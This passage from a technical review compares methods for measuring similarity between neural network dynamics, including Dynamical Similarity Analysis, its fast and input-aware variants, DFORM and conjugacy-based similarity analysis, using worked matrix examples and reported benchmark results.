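Nobody knows in advance which nonlinear measurements a network needs, so Ostrow and colleagues use past activity instead. Consider the system that makes a quarter turn at each step, and record only its first unit: 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and so on. After a 0, the next value is sometimes −1 and sometimes 1, so the current value isn't enough to predict it. The current and previous values together are enough, because the next value is always minus the previous one:

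$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1}\\ x_t\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_t\\ x_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

More generally, Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, under suitable conditions, enough delayed copies of a partial recording reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. The delayed copies therefore substitute for unrecorded units and supply the extra measurements that the Koopman approach requires.

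### The four steps of DSA

The first step is to stack delayed copies. With $d$ copies spaced $\tau$ time steps apart, the row for time $t$ is

$$h_t = (x_t,\ x_{t-\tau},\ \dots,\ x_{t-(d-1)\tau}),$$

which holds $d$ times as many numbers as there are units. The rows from all trials form one tall matrix $H$. The analyst doesn't average over trials first, because noise helps here: small random perturbations show how the system responds when something pushes it off its path.

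The second step reduces $H$ by singular value decomposition, $H = V\Sigma U^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are patterns over time, ordered by how much of $H$ they account for. The analyst keeps the first $r$ columns, which give each time point $r$ coordinates, $v_t$.

In the third step, least squares gives the $r \times r$ matrix $A$ that best predicts each time point from the one before, $v_{t+1} \approx A v_t$.

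The last step compares the matrices of the two systems:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C^{\top}C = I}\ \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert_F .$$

Here $C$ appears twice because a dynamics matrix assigns a movement to each position, and both have to rotate together. Rotating only the movements would change the dynamics. If $C$ were a half turn, replacing $A_y$ with $CA_y$ would change a system that decays smoothly into one that flips sign at every step.

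The two systems must have the same rank $r$, but they can have different numbers of units, trials and time points. DSA also doesn't need row $t$ of one recording to correspond to row $t$ of the other, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance do. It does need evenly spaced time points. Because $A$ describes one sampling interval, recordings at different rates produce different matrices. For example, recording only every second step of a system with $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$ gives the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.81, 0.25)$. The distance between this recording and one of every step is 0.27, even though both are of the same system.

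The second step also whitens the coordinates, meaning that they all have the same overall size, because it takes them from $V$ without $\Sigma$. This affects the earlier pair with the doubled coordinate. Without whitening, the matrix for X has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the matrix for Y has rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0), and no rotation makes them equal. After whitening, the two sets of coordinates are identical and DSA gives 0, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance gave false negatives.

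DSA searches for the best $C$ by gradient descent, whereas Procrustes distance has an exact solution. Ostrow and colleagues found that scores levelled off after about 200 iterations. The problem is not convex, so the search can stop at a poor $C$ and give a distance that is too large.

They also give an angular form of the distance,

$$\theta(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C^{\top}C = I}\ \arccos\frac{\langle A_x,\ C A_y C^{-1}\rangle}{\lVert A_x\rVert_F\,\lVert A_y\rVert_F},$$

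where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. It runs from 0 to π. For the 1-second and 2-second rings, sampled every quarter of a second, the two matrices are rotations by 90 and 45 degrees. The angular distance is π/4 ≈ 0.79, exactly the difference between the two turning angles, and the plain distance is 1.08. DSA therefore counts a difference in speed as a difference in dynamics.

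The two forms can give different results because the angular form does not depend on the overall size of the matrices. The angular distance between $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.45, 0.25)$ is 0, although the second system decays far faster. The plain distance is 0.51.

### A worked example with 2 × 2 matrices

Let $A_x = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$, a system whose first coordinate shrinks by a tenth and whose second shrinks by half at every step. We compare it with three other systems below.

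| $A_y$ | Eigenvalues | Plain distance | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.5, 0.9) | 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| diag(0.9, 0.7) | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5) | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

In the first row, the two coordinates are swapped, and a quarter turn swaps them back. In the second row, one eigenvalue differs by 0.2, which no rotation can remove. When both matrices are symmetric, as they are here, the plain distance is the mismatch between their eigenvalues under the best pairing.

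The third matrix has the same eigenvalues as $A_x$, but its eigenvectors are not at right angles. The two systems are conjugate, because the change of coordinates that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 - 2.5\,x_2,\ x_2)$ turns one into the other exactly. But this change is a shear, and $C$ may only rotate or reflect, so the distance between them is not zero. The squared distance is the sum of the two matrices' squared sizes, 1.06 and 2.06, minus twice their overlap. The largest overlap that any rotation achieves is 1.195, so the squared distance is $1.06 + 2.06 - 2(1.195) = 0.73$, and the distance is 0.85. This conjugate pair therefore scores four times as high as the pair in the second row, whose decay rates differ.

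Whether that is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to measure. When the third system starts from (0, 1), its distance from the origin grows from 1 to about 1.5 over three steps before it shrinks, whereas every state of $A_x$ moves closer to the origin at each step. A researcher who studies how networks amplify brief signals would want a metric to respond to this difference, but a researcher who wants conjugate systems to score 0 would not.

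Ostrow and colleagues note that an analyst who only wants to identify conjugacy can let $C$ be any invertible matrix. The third distance then drops to 0, but the score is no longer a true metric. For example, if $A_x$ has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) and $A_y$ is half the identity matrix, the distance is 1 because no $C$ changes $A_y$. If the two matrices are swapped, $C$ can bring the off-diagonal entry arbitrarily close to 0, so the distance is 0.

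Whitening often makes the restriction to orthogonal $C$ matter less. If one recording is exactly a sheared copy of the other and the analyst keeps every direction, the whitened coordinates differ only by a rotation and DSA gives 0. This no longer holds when the two recordings cover different states, for instance because each system has its own noise, or when truncating to a low rank discards different directions from each. Whitening also doesn't correct for nonlinear changes of coordinates, which is one reason researchers dispute whether DSA measures conjugacy.

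### Which parts of DSA are necessary?

Ostrow and colleagues removed DSA's delays and its fitted matrix in turn to find out whether it needs both. They used two networks trained to produce sine waves at a range of frequencies, a plain RNN and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a type of RNN that learns when to keep and when to overwrite its state. Both networks produce each frequency with its own limit cycle, but the cycles are arranged differently in state space.

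They computed four angular distances between the two networks: Procrustes distance on trial-averaged trajectories, the same distance with delayed copies added, DSA without delays, and full DSA. The networks came out as highly similar only under full DSA, so neither the delays nor the matrix was enough alone. They also compared timing alone, using a Procrustes distance between the networks' power spectra (how much of the activity falls at each frequency), which was 1.41.

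This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of networks whose correct score is presumably close to 0. A metric that always returned 0 would have done best in this comparison. A fuller ablation would add a pair that should score high and check whether each version still scores it higher than the first pair.

### Choosing the delays, the interval and the rank

The analyst using DSA must choose how many delayed copies to stack, how far apart to space them, and how many dimensions to keep. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) observes that the linear fit can capture nonlinear dynamics if the delay is long enough, but that tuning the delay causes difficulties in practice.

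With too few copies, the current window does not determine the next one, as with the single unit above, and the fitted matrix predicts poorly. The spacing between copies can also be too short or too long. If it is very short, each copy nearly repeats the one before. If it is half the period of an oscillation, the delayed copy is the current value with its sign reversed, which also adds no information. In a chaotic system, values far apart in time are nearly unrelated.

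A rank that is too low discards part of the dynamics, so two different systems may look alike. If the rank is too high, the comparison includes directions that contain mostly noise, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) warns that these produce spurious modes. An analyst can check for too high a rank by comparing two recordings of the same system, which should score close to 0.

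The usual way to choose all three is to try a grid of values and see how well each fitted matrix predicts the next time step. Ostrow and colleagues use the prediction error, the share of variance explained, or the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for extra parameters. They report that prediction was robust to the exact choice for one of their tasks, a memory task for RNNs. Even so, their settings varied widely between experiments:

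| Experiment | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| RNNs trained on a memory task | 75 | 100 |
| Three small decision-making systems | 100 | 50 |
| Ring attractors under changes of shape | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ring attractors cut open into lines | 10 | 100 |
| Summary statistics of image networks during training | 4 | 45 |
| Activity of small networks during training | 100 | 500 |

For the memory task they first reduced each network to ten dimensions, so 75 delays gave 750 columns, of which 100 dimensions survived.

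Behrad and colleagues compared several automatic ways of choosing the number and spacing of delays, using simulated data from the Lorenz attractor. They fitted a matrix with each choice and measured its error on held-out data as a fraction of the data's magnitude. At 1,000 time points, a grid search with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a stricter relative of AIC, had an error of 0.000015 and took 6.3 seconds. A faster heuristic had an error of 0.0019 and took a quarter of a second. Two standard methods from the study of chaotic time series were about as fast but had errors between 0.18 and 0.35. Another had errors of 0.44 to 0.73, and its running time grew to about 400 seconds at 12,000 time points.

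BIC performed best, but it often selected the largest number of delays in the grid, so the analyst's choice of grid partly determined the result. Behrad and colleagues conclude that no current procedure is reliable across tasks and sample sizes. Low prediction error also doesn't guarantee that the scores will separate different systems. But tuning the settings until they do causes problems when the same systems serve as the test.

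### Faster alignment with fastDSA

Speed matters when a study compares many networks. Ostrow and colleagues report that one DSA comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a V100 data-centre GPU. One of their experiments had 240 networks, or 28,680 pairs. At 30 seconds each, comparing them one after another would take about ten days.

fastDSA, the method of Behrad and colleagues, keeps the same distance but picks the rank automatically and searches for $C$ in a cheaper way. For the rank, it uses a threshold from random matrix theory. Pure noise spreads over all directions and gives a bulk of small singular values, while structured activity gives a few large ones. The threshold is a fixed multiple of the median singular value, where the multiple depends only on the proportions of the matrix, and fastDSA keeps everything above it. The two systems usually yield different ranks, so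 fastDSA takes the larger. Behrad and colleagues justify this by showing that prediction error rose quickly when the rank was too low but only slightly when it was somewhat too high.

They checked the threshold on the Lorenz attractor, after spreading its three variables over 128 artificial recording channels. It gave the correct rank of 3, even with moderate noise, whereas AIC and BIC kept improving as the rank rose beyond 3. On delay-stacked data, where no single rank is correct, it chose ranks close to the point where the prediction error stopped falling steeply. The threshold tends to overestimate the rank in very clean data, because there is little noise to estimate from the median. The chosen rank also depends on the noise level. For one set of simulated networks, it was 156 and 174 at the two lowest noise levels and 29 at the highest. A benchmark that varies noise will therefore also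 vary the rank unless the researcher fixes it.

The slow part of the original search is keeping $C$ orthogonal after every update. Behrad and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- The penalty version lets $C$ drift away from orthogonality, adds a penalty for doing so, and replaces $C$ with the nearest rotation at the end.
- The Riemannian version moves along the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form, and returns to it after every step.
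- The Landing version takes similar steps but skips the return, relying on a weak pull towards the surface.

To measure accuracy, Behrad and colleagues generated pairs of matrices with 2 to 256 rows in which one matrix was a rotated copy of the other, so the correct distance was 0. They ran each method ten times per size and counted any score below 0.001 as 0. The penalty and Landing versions were the fastest. The Riemannian version was faster than the original search on matrices of up to about 32 rows but slower on larger ones. Beyond two rows, the penalty and Riemannian versions soon failed to reach 0. Landing reached it more often than the original search, and its error fell as the matrices grew, so they recommend it as the default.

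This test used only symmetric matrices, which can stretch or shrink states but cannot rotate them, so it does not cover oscillations. The evidence for oscillations comes from simulated ring attractors, where all three versions gave scores similar to the original DSA's.

The size of the speed-up is less clear. For changes of shape in the ring attractor, the fastDSA paper gives a factor of about 15 in its results section and at least 150 in its discussion. For the change from a line to a ring, it gives 15 in one place and about 100 in another. The new versions needed more iterations in every case (for example, 117 instead of 84), but each iteration was much shorter. Even a factor of 15 would cut the ten days above to about 16 hours.

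Behrad and colleagues also compare fastDSA with a quicker method that looks only at eigenvalues. They built two nonlinear systems whose linear parts have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and fastDSA separated them better than the eigenvalue method did. They take this as evidence that fastDSA detects differences in eigenvectors. However, the second system's linear part is the first's rotated by 45 degrees, and DSA ignores rotations by design, so the separation must come from something else, such as the small nonlinear terms or the states that the simulations visited. A better test would use eigenvectors that are not at right angles, as in the last row of the 2 × 2 example.

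### Separating dynamics from input with InputDSA

DSA treats each system as if it had no external inputs. As *InputDSA* points out, two similar systems may therefore come out as different if they receive different inputs. DSA can also give two different systems a distance of 0. The earlier halving and adding systems both went through 8, 4, 2, 1, so a fit without inputs gives $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$ for both.

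Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) designed InputDSA for this problem. According to Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, who applied the method, it fits

$$v_{t+1} = A v_t + B u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $A$ describes the system's internal dynamics and $B$ describes how the input enters. The comparison uses the controllability matrix of each system, which lists the effect of an input at once, one step later, two steps later and so on: $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and onwards. From this the analyst gets a joint score, a score for the internal dynamics and a score for the input. One can also compare $A$ and $B$ separately, each with its own best alignment.

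Even when the inputs are included in the fit, InputDSA needs them to vary independently of the state. In the example, the inputs −4, −2 and −1 are always minus half the current state, so the data perfectly fit both $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$, in which the input has no effect. One more input that breaks the pattern removes this ambiguity. If the system is at 1, receives +3 and moves to 4, only $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ fit all the data. Such inputs can be hard to arrange when a network controls a body or a simulated robot, because its actions affect what it senses next.

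In one such case, Mai and Clarke trained agents to move simulated bodies using echo state networks, in which the recurrent connections stay fixed and training changes only the readout. The inputs to the fit included the agent's own previous action. They compared the ten best and ten worst of 100 networks and found that the best had similar dynamics, while the worst differed from one another. Each network was trained only once, so some of the difference in performance may be due to luck.

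InputDSA normally fits $A$ and $B$ by subspace identification, a technique from control engineering that can handle systems in which some of the state is unobserved. On Mai and Clarke's echo state networks, this fit became numerically unstable, and some joint distances exceeded a million. They suspect that nearly singular matrices were the cause, since echo state networks operate close to the edge of chaos. They switched to an ordinary least-squares fit, which gave stable scores and was acceptable because they could record every unit. Scores this large are easy to spot, but a milder instability might be mistaken for a real difference.

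### Aligning the equations with DFORM

DFORM avoids the linear approximation by searching directly for a change of coordinates between the two systems. To do this, it needs each system's velocity at any given state. This is available for simulated systems and trained RNNs, but a brain recording requires fitting a model first.

The change of coordinates $h$ has a linear part, which can rotate, stretch and shift the state space, followed by a smooth nonlinear deformation generated by a small neural network. Training adjusts the linear part first, then both parts together. At each sampled state, DFORM maps the first system's velocity through $h$ and measures its angle to the second system's velocity. It then does the reverse, using the inverse of $h$. Chen and colleagues average the cosine of the angle separately for each direction and use the lower average as the similarity. Subtracting it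 from 1 gives a dissimilarity between 0 and 2. This dissimilarity depends only on the angles, so it is 0 for the 1-second and 2-second rings.

Chen and colleagues first restricted $h$ to a linear map and tested it on pairs of linear systems. When a linear change of coordinates connected the two systems, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.05, even with 128 dimensions. When the systems were equivalent but only a nonlinear map could connect them, most dissimilarities were below 0.2. For non-equivalent systems with 16 dimensions, the dissimilarity rose steadily with the number of directions in which one system grew and the other decayed.

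As expected, the nonlinear map gave lower dissimilarities than the linear one. Two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining rhythm, have limit cycles of very different shape. The dissimilarity between them was 0.096 with the linear map and 0.029 with the nonlinear one. In 30 experiments with eight-dimensional systems and a known nonlinear change of coordinates, the nonlinear map again reliably gave lower dissimilarities, but those from the linear map were already below 0.1.

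Small scores do not prove that two systems are equivalent. Chen and colleagues compared a line attractor with slightly perturbed versions of it, some with one stable state and some with several. The two perturbed groups scored as clearly different from each other, but the line attractor scored as fairly similar to both, although it is equivalent to neither. Chen and colleagues regard this as a strength because the networks behave alike over short periods. In a benchmark of strict equivalence, this similarity would count as a false positive.

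The search also has many solutions. If $h$ aligns two systems, then moving every state a little way along its own trajectory before applying $h$ aligns them equally well. This is harmless for linear systems, but for nonlinear ones the search can get stuck on a wrong alignment. In some runs, DFORM matched the motion around the origin almost perfectly but put the other fixed points in the wrong positions. Keeping the best of five random starts usually solved this. Chen and colleagues prove that the ambiguity affects any method that aligns inexact linear approximations, and they apply this criticism to DSA too. DFORM at least lets one check where the fixed points end up, whereas DSA provides no map between the original state spaces.

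The two systems must also have the same number of dimensions, because no smooth invertible map connects spaces of different dimension. The score depends on which states are sampled, and it gives no information about an attractor outside the sampled region. The largest run, which compared two 100-dimensional systems, took around 20 minutes on a V100 GPU, and each extra random start adds to the run time.

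Chen and colleagues get around the first limit by aligning a large system to a small template, such as a two-dimensional limit cycle, and scoring only the first two coordinates. They recovered a saddle limit cycle this way in an 18-dimensional system whose simulated trajectories showed no obvious structure. They also applied the method to 30 models, each with 100 units, that other researchers had fitted to human brain scans. A dissimilarity of about 0.2 separated the models in which simulations had found a stable limit cycle from the rest. The method can show whether a network contains a particular kind of attractor, but it doesn't compare two large networks.

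The table sets these methods beside the two geometric ones.

| Metric | Data needed | What it ignores | Settings | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | States paired by moment or input | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale | Correction for small samples | Very low; direct formula |
| Procrustes distance | Paired states with equal dimensions | Rotation and reflection; shift and scale after preparation | Scaling, common dimension | Very low; exact solution |
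| DSA | Evenly sampled trajectories, no pairing | Rotation and reflection of the whitened, delayed coordinates | Number of delays, interval, rank | 30 seconds to a few minutes on a V100 |
| fastDSA | As for DSA | As for DSA | Number of delays, interval, choice of search; rank is automatic | About 15 to 150 times less than DSA, by its developers' figures |
| InputDSA | Trajectories and inputs that vary independently of the state | Differences in input, in the score for internal dynamics | As for DSA, plus the fitting method and type of score | Two matrices to fit per system; the subspace fit can be unstable |
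| DFORM | Velocities at any state, equal dimensions | Smooth changes of coordinates, speed | Sampled region, training schedule, number of random starts | Around 20 minutes per start for 100 dimensions on a V100 |

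## Simulated pairs with matching or different dynamics

Researchers have tested metrics for false positives with simulated pairs of systems that have different dynamics but the same average path, and for false negatives with pairs that have the same dynamics in different coordinates (conjugate pairs). Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) did well on the earliest pairs of both kinds, but Godara and colleagues later built conjugate pairs that it scored as different.

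### Three decision networks with the same average path

Ostrow and colleagues used three small noisy networks from a 2023 study by Galgali, Sahani and Mante. Each models a strategy for deciding between two options from noisy evidence. The first has two point attractors, one per choice, and its state moves further from the middle once it leans toward one choice. The second has a line attractor, so it adds up the evidence and keeps the total. The third has a single stable fixed point at the origin, so the effect of old evidence fades.

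With the same inputs, the three networks would follow different paths. An optimiser therefore adjusted the inputs to the second and third networks until their average trajectories coincided with the first network's. In a linear network such inputs always exist. The average state follows

$$m_t = A\,m_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where $A$ describes the internal dynamics and $b_t$ is the average input. For any path and any $A$, setting $b_t = m_t - A\,m_{t-1}$ produces that path. The average trajectory therefore says nothing about $A$ unless the inputs are known. The earlier halving and adding systems, which both go through 8, 4, 2, 1, are a one-dimensional case.

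Ostrow and colleagues drew each network's parameters at random, simulated 200 noisy trials, and computed DSA and Procrustes distance for pairs of networks. A linear classifier trained on the DSA scores then named the type of network almost perfectly. The Procrustes scores did not separate the types. (The paper gives 100 networks of each type but only 5,000 comparisons, which is about the number of pairs among 100 networks in total.)

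Procrustes distance could not have told the systems apart, because it was computed only from their average paths, which were identical by design. The result shows that DSA uses information beyond the average path, but not that every geometric metric would fail.

That extra information comes from noise, whose effects persist along a line attractor but fade near a single stable fixed point. If $P_t$ is the covariance of the states across trials and $S_t$ is the covariance of the noise that enters at step $t$, then in a linear network

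$$P_t = A\,P_{t-1}A^{\top} + S_t .$$

The input $b_t$ no longer appears, so tuning it cannot hide $A$. Suppose noise with variance 1 enters the halving and adding systems at every step. After one, two and three steps, the variance across trials is 1, 1.25 and 1.31 in the halving system, but 1, 2 and 3 in the adding system.

### Geometric metrics that use the noise

Stochastic shape distance, which Duong and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends Procrustes distance to noisy responses. It compares the average and the covariance at each time point, after the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

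$$d^2 = \min_{Q}\sum_t \Big[(2-\alpha)\,\lVert m_x(t) - Q\,m_y(t)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{B}^2\big(P_x(t),\,Q P_y(t) Q^{\top}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the Bures metric, a distance between covariance matrices. For a single unit, it is the difference between the two standard deviations. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which gives Procrustes distance on the averages, to 2, where the averages have no effect.

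Duong and colleagues developed the measure for static inputs, and it does not model how one state leads to the next. Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, still used it in two examples to separate a network's internal dynamics from its external input. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, it distinguished systems with the same average trajectories. A metric can therefore pass this kind of test without modelling dynamics.

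However, this works only if the two systems receive the same noise, because the covariance depends on $S_t$ as well as $A$. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* revisited the three decision networks and tuned their noise as well as their inputs, so that their averages and covariances matched at every time point. Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance could no longer tell the networks apart. DSA could still distinguish them if its delays and rank were well chosen, but it could fail with other settings.

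The proposed metric, causal optimal transport distance, also separated the networks. It uses the covariances between time points to calculate how the noise at each step affects all later states, then compares those effects in the two systems. Noise at one step can only be matched with noise at the same step, so the comparison cannot use information from the future.

The table uses the halving and adding systems to show what each of these distances responds to. Noise with variance 1 enters the halving system at each of three steps. In the first column, the adding system receives the same noise. In the second, its noise has variances 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, which gives both systems the same spread at every step. The third column compares the halving system with a copy of itself whose noise has twice the standard deviation. The last row is DSA without delays, which is the difference between the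 two systems' best one-number rules for predicting the next state. The two noise-based distances use $\alpha = 1$.

| Distance | Halving and adding, equal noise | Halving and adding, tuned noise | Halving twice, doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes on averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic shape distance | 0.66 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Causal optimal transport | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Difference in fitted rule | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

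Only the last row orders the pairs correctly by dynamics, with 0 for the pair that shares them. Both noise-based distances count the amount of noise as a difference between systems, and here it outweighs the difference in dynamics. But the margin in the last row is tiny, because the average path is much larger than the noise and dominates the fit. It grows from 0.02 to 0.39 if the standard deviation of the noise in the first column rises from 1 to 10. The result of such a test therefore depends on how strong the noise is relative to the shared path.

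The optimal transport study includes another pair of systems with nearly the same shape, based on how the motor cortex prepares a movement. In the first system, activity builds up along a preparatory direction and then rotates 90 degrees into a readout direction. The second system contains only a noisy copy of the readout. Early activity predicts the later movement in the first system but not in the second. As the researchers shrank the preparatory activity, Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance fell towards 0, while DSA and causal optimal transport levelled off well above 0.

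DSA did worse in a comparison of image generators. The researchers gave ten prompts to two versions of the same text-to-image diffusion model and recorded 60 internal trajectories for each prompt and random seed. Trajectories for the same prompt should be closer than those for different prompts. Stochastic shape distance and causal optimal transport showed this pattern, but DSA and Procrustes distance did not. The correct answer is less certain here than in the simulations because nobody specified these models' dynamics by hand. The researchers had also reduced each trajectory from 16,384 dimensions to ten before computing any distance.

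### Stretching a ring and cutting it open

To test whether DSA ignores shape, Ostrow and colleagues simulated a ring attractor network of the kind that tracks which way an animal's head is pointing. A bump of activity marks the current direction. Constant input pushed the bump around the ring at a roughly steady speed, with some noise. They then passed each unit's activity $s$ through the curve

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}.$$

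This curve is continuous and always increasing, so it is invertible, and the new recording is conjugate to the old one. As $\beta$ rises, the bump narrows and the ring bends out of its plane into more dimensions.

Ostrow and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 4 and compared every version with the one at 0.1. The correct score for every comparison is 0. DSA stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, which they attributed to approximation or numerical error, while Procrustes distance changed with $\beta$.

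This was probably an easy case for DSA. A bump circling at a steady speed produces a nearly periodic signal. Bending the ring changes the strength of the signal's harmonics but not its period, and DSA's whitening step gives strong and weak directions the same size. A limit cycle with the same period might well have also scored close to 0, so the test does not show that DSA can recognise a ring attractor as such.

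The opposite test changed the topology. Removing neurons from one stretch of the ring cuts it open and leaves a curved line attractor. If $c$ is the number of neurons removed and $\ell$ is the greatest distance between connected neurons, then $\alpha = 1 - c/\ell$ runs from 0, a fully open line, to 1, an intact ring. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight above.) The input now had a fixed size but flipped its sign at random, which kept the bump from getting stuck at one end of the line.

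Ostrow and colleagues compared each network with the one at $\alpha = 0$. DSA stayed near 0 for most of the range and then jumped almost to π/2, the midpoint of its angular scale. In principle, the jump should come at $\alpha = 1$, because every smaller value gives a line, but it came at about 0.9. They had expected noise in the data to make the jump come slightly early, presumably because noise can carry the bump across a narrow gap.

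Behrad and colleagues repeated both tests with the three versions of fastDSA. As with DSA, the scores from all three stayed flat when the ring was bent and rose when the line closed. Procrustes distance again failed both tests. These results show that the faster search preserves DSA's behaviour, but they are not an independent check, because the study used the same kind of network and included two of DSA's developers. In their plots, the scores begin to rise at about $\alpha = 0.7$, earlier than in the original. This would count as a false positive in a benchmark that requires a jump at exactly 1, so anyone who reuses the test needs to decide in advance how early a metric may respond.

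### Comparing eigenvalues alone

Behrad and colleagues used kwDSA as the quicker method for comparison. It fits the linear rule with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are and so replaces a long list of nonlinear measurements. It then compares only the eigenvalues of the two rules, using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set has to move to match the other. kwDSA is fast because it doesn't have to search for a rotation.

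kwDSA and fastDSA were run on the line-to-ring test with white noise added to the recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios of 855, 213, 8.3 and 0.6. fastDSA detected the change at every noise level. kwDSA responded less strongly, and its performance worsened as the noise grew. Part of this difference may arise because a distance between eigenvalues and an angle between matrices are measured on different scales. A fairer measure of sensitivity would divide the jump in each metric's score by the spread of its scores across repeated runs.

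Behrad and colleagues also criticize kwDSA for barely distinguishing the two nonlinear systems with equal eigenvalues, but a metric meant to detect conjugacy should not distinguish them. Both systems have a single stable fixed point with the same two decay rates, and the simulations started near it. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, each system is conjugate to its linear part near that point, and one linear part is a rotated copy of the other. The correct score for conjugacy is therefore 0, and kwDSA came closer to it than fastDSA did. If the metric should also capture finer features of the motion, fastDSA's score may be better.

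### Is an orthogonal alignment the right test?

DSA can assign different dynamics to two conjugate systems, although Ostrow and colleagues conclude that it "quantifies how far two dynamical systems are from being conjugate". The earlier rules $x \to x/2$ and $y \to y/8$ are conjugate through $y = x^3$, but the numbers fitted to their raw states differ by 0.375. Adding delayed copies of the states provides no new information, because every past value is a fixed multiple of the current one. Rotating or reflecting a one-dimensional state also leaves the fitted number unchanged.

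Measuring $x$ and $x^3$ in the first system, and $y^{1/3}$ and $y$ in the second, solves the problem. Both pairs then follow the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\ 0.125)$, so the difference is 0.

Godara and colleagues ask which alignments a metric should allow once the measurements have been chosen. Let $\Phi$ be the list of measurements for the first system and $F$ the matrix that advances them by one step, so that $\Phi(f(x)) = F\,\Phi(x)$. Let $\Psi$ and $G$ be the same for the second system. If a relabelling of states $h$ is a conjugacy, one can write the second system's measurements of the relabelled state in terms of the first system's measurements, $\Psi(h(x)) = P\,\Phi(x)$. Stepping the first system and then relabelling gives $PF\,\Phi(x)$, while relabelling and then stepping the second system gives $GP\,\Phi(x)$. These are equal for every state because $h$ is a conjugacy, so $PF = GP$.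 The alignment matrix $P$ comes from a relabelling of states, whereas DSA searches over orthogonal matrices. Godara and colleagues argue that an orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

It is not necessary because $P$ need not be orthogonal, as with the sheared pair of 2 × 2 matrices, to which DSA gave 0.85. When both lists of measurements are orthonormal and complete, $P$ is orthogonal only if the relabelling preserves the weight the comparison gives to each region of states. If all states on a line have equal weight, a shift or a reflection preserves these weights, but doubling every value does not.

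How much this objection matters depends on how the states are weighted. DSA's whitening step weights each system's states by how often that system's trajectories visit them. If the second system's trajectories are relabelled copies of the first's, any relabelling preserves these weights, so the objection matters most when whitening is not enough.

Orthogonal alignment is not sufficient because many orthogonal matrices do not come from a relabelling. For example, measuring $x$ and $x^2$ in the earlier system $x \to x/2$ gives the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\ 0.25)$. A system with two independent coordinates, one that halves at each step and one that shrinks to a quarter, gives the same matrix when we measure the coordinates themselves. The DSA distance between the two matrices is therefore 0, but the systems are not conjugate because no continuous, invertible relabelling turns a line into a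 plane. The matrices do not capture the fact that the second measurement in the first system is always the square of the first, and a relabelling preserves such products while a general rotation does not.

A complete list of measurements can still produce false positives, as a counterexample from Godara and colleagues shows. Each state in their two systems is a sequence of symbols that runs infinitely in both directions, plus one extra bit that never changes. Each step shifts the sequence by one place. One system uses two symbols and the other three. In both, the measurements fall into infinitely many chains that the dynamics shift by one place, so an infinite-dimensional rotation aligns the full Koopman operators exactly. But conjugate systems must have the same number of fixed points, and the first system has four while the second has six, so they are not conjugate.

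### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only alignments that come from relabellings. The analyst first chooses a family of candidate relabellings $h_\theta$. For each candidate, least squares gives the matrix $P_\theta$ that best predicts $\Psi(h_\theta(x))$ from $\Phi(x)$ over a set of sample states. The score is the smallest mismatch that any candidate achieves:

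$$d_{\mathrm{CSA}}(F,G) = \min_{\theta}\ \frac{\lVert P_\theta F - G P_\theta\rVert_F}{\lVert P_\theta\rVert_F}.$$

The two lists of measurements can differ in length because $P_\theta$ need not be square. Like several other similarity scores, CSA is not a metric in the mathematical sense.

CSA still needs suitable measurements. If we measure only $x$ in the halving system and only $y$ in its partner, then $P_\theta$ is a single number and cancels out of the formula, so the score is $|0.5 - 0.125| = 0.375$ for every candidate, including the correct one.

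The first experiments used the logistic map, $f_k(x) = k\,x(1-x)$, on the interval from 0 to 1. Godara and colleagues took ten values of $k$ from 2, where the system settles on one fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. They made a conjugate copy of each map by relabelling its states with $h_\theta(x) = x + \theta\sin(\pi x)$. They compared two 10 × 10 tables of scores, one comparing the original maps with each other and one comparing the originals with the copies. A metric that is unaffected by relabelling should give two identical tables.

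As $\theta$ rose from 0 to 0.30, the correlation between DSA's two tables fell below 0.5. CSA's stayed close to 1, and the search recovered the $\theta$ that the researchers had used. In another experiment, they kept the maps unchanged but described one side with sines and cosines and the other with Legendre polynomials. CSA's scores had a correlation of 0.977 with the reference and a normalised error of 0.212, compared with 0.671 and 0.741 for DSA.

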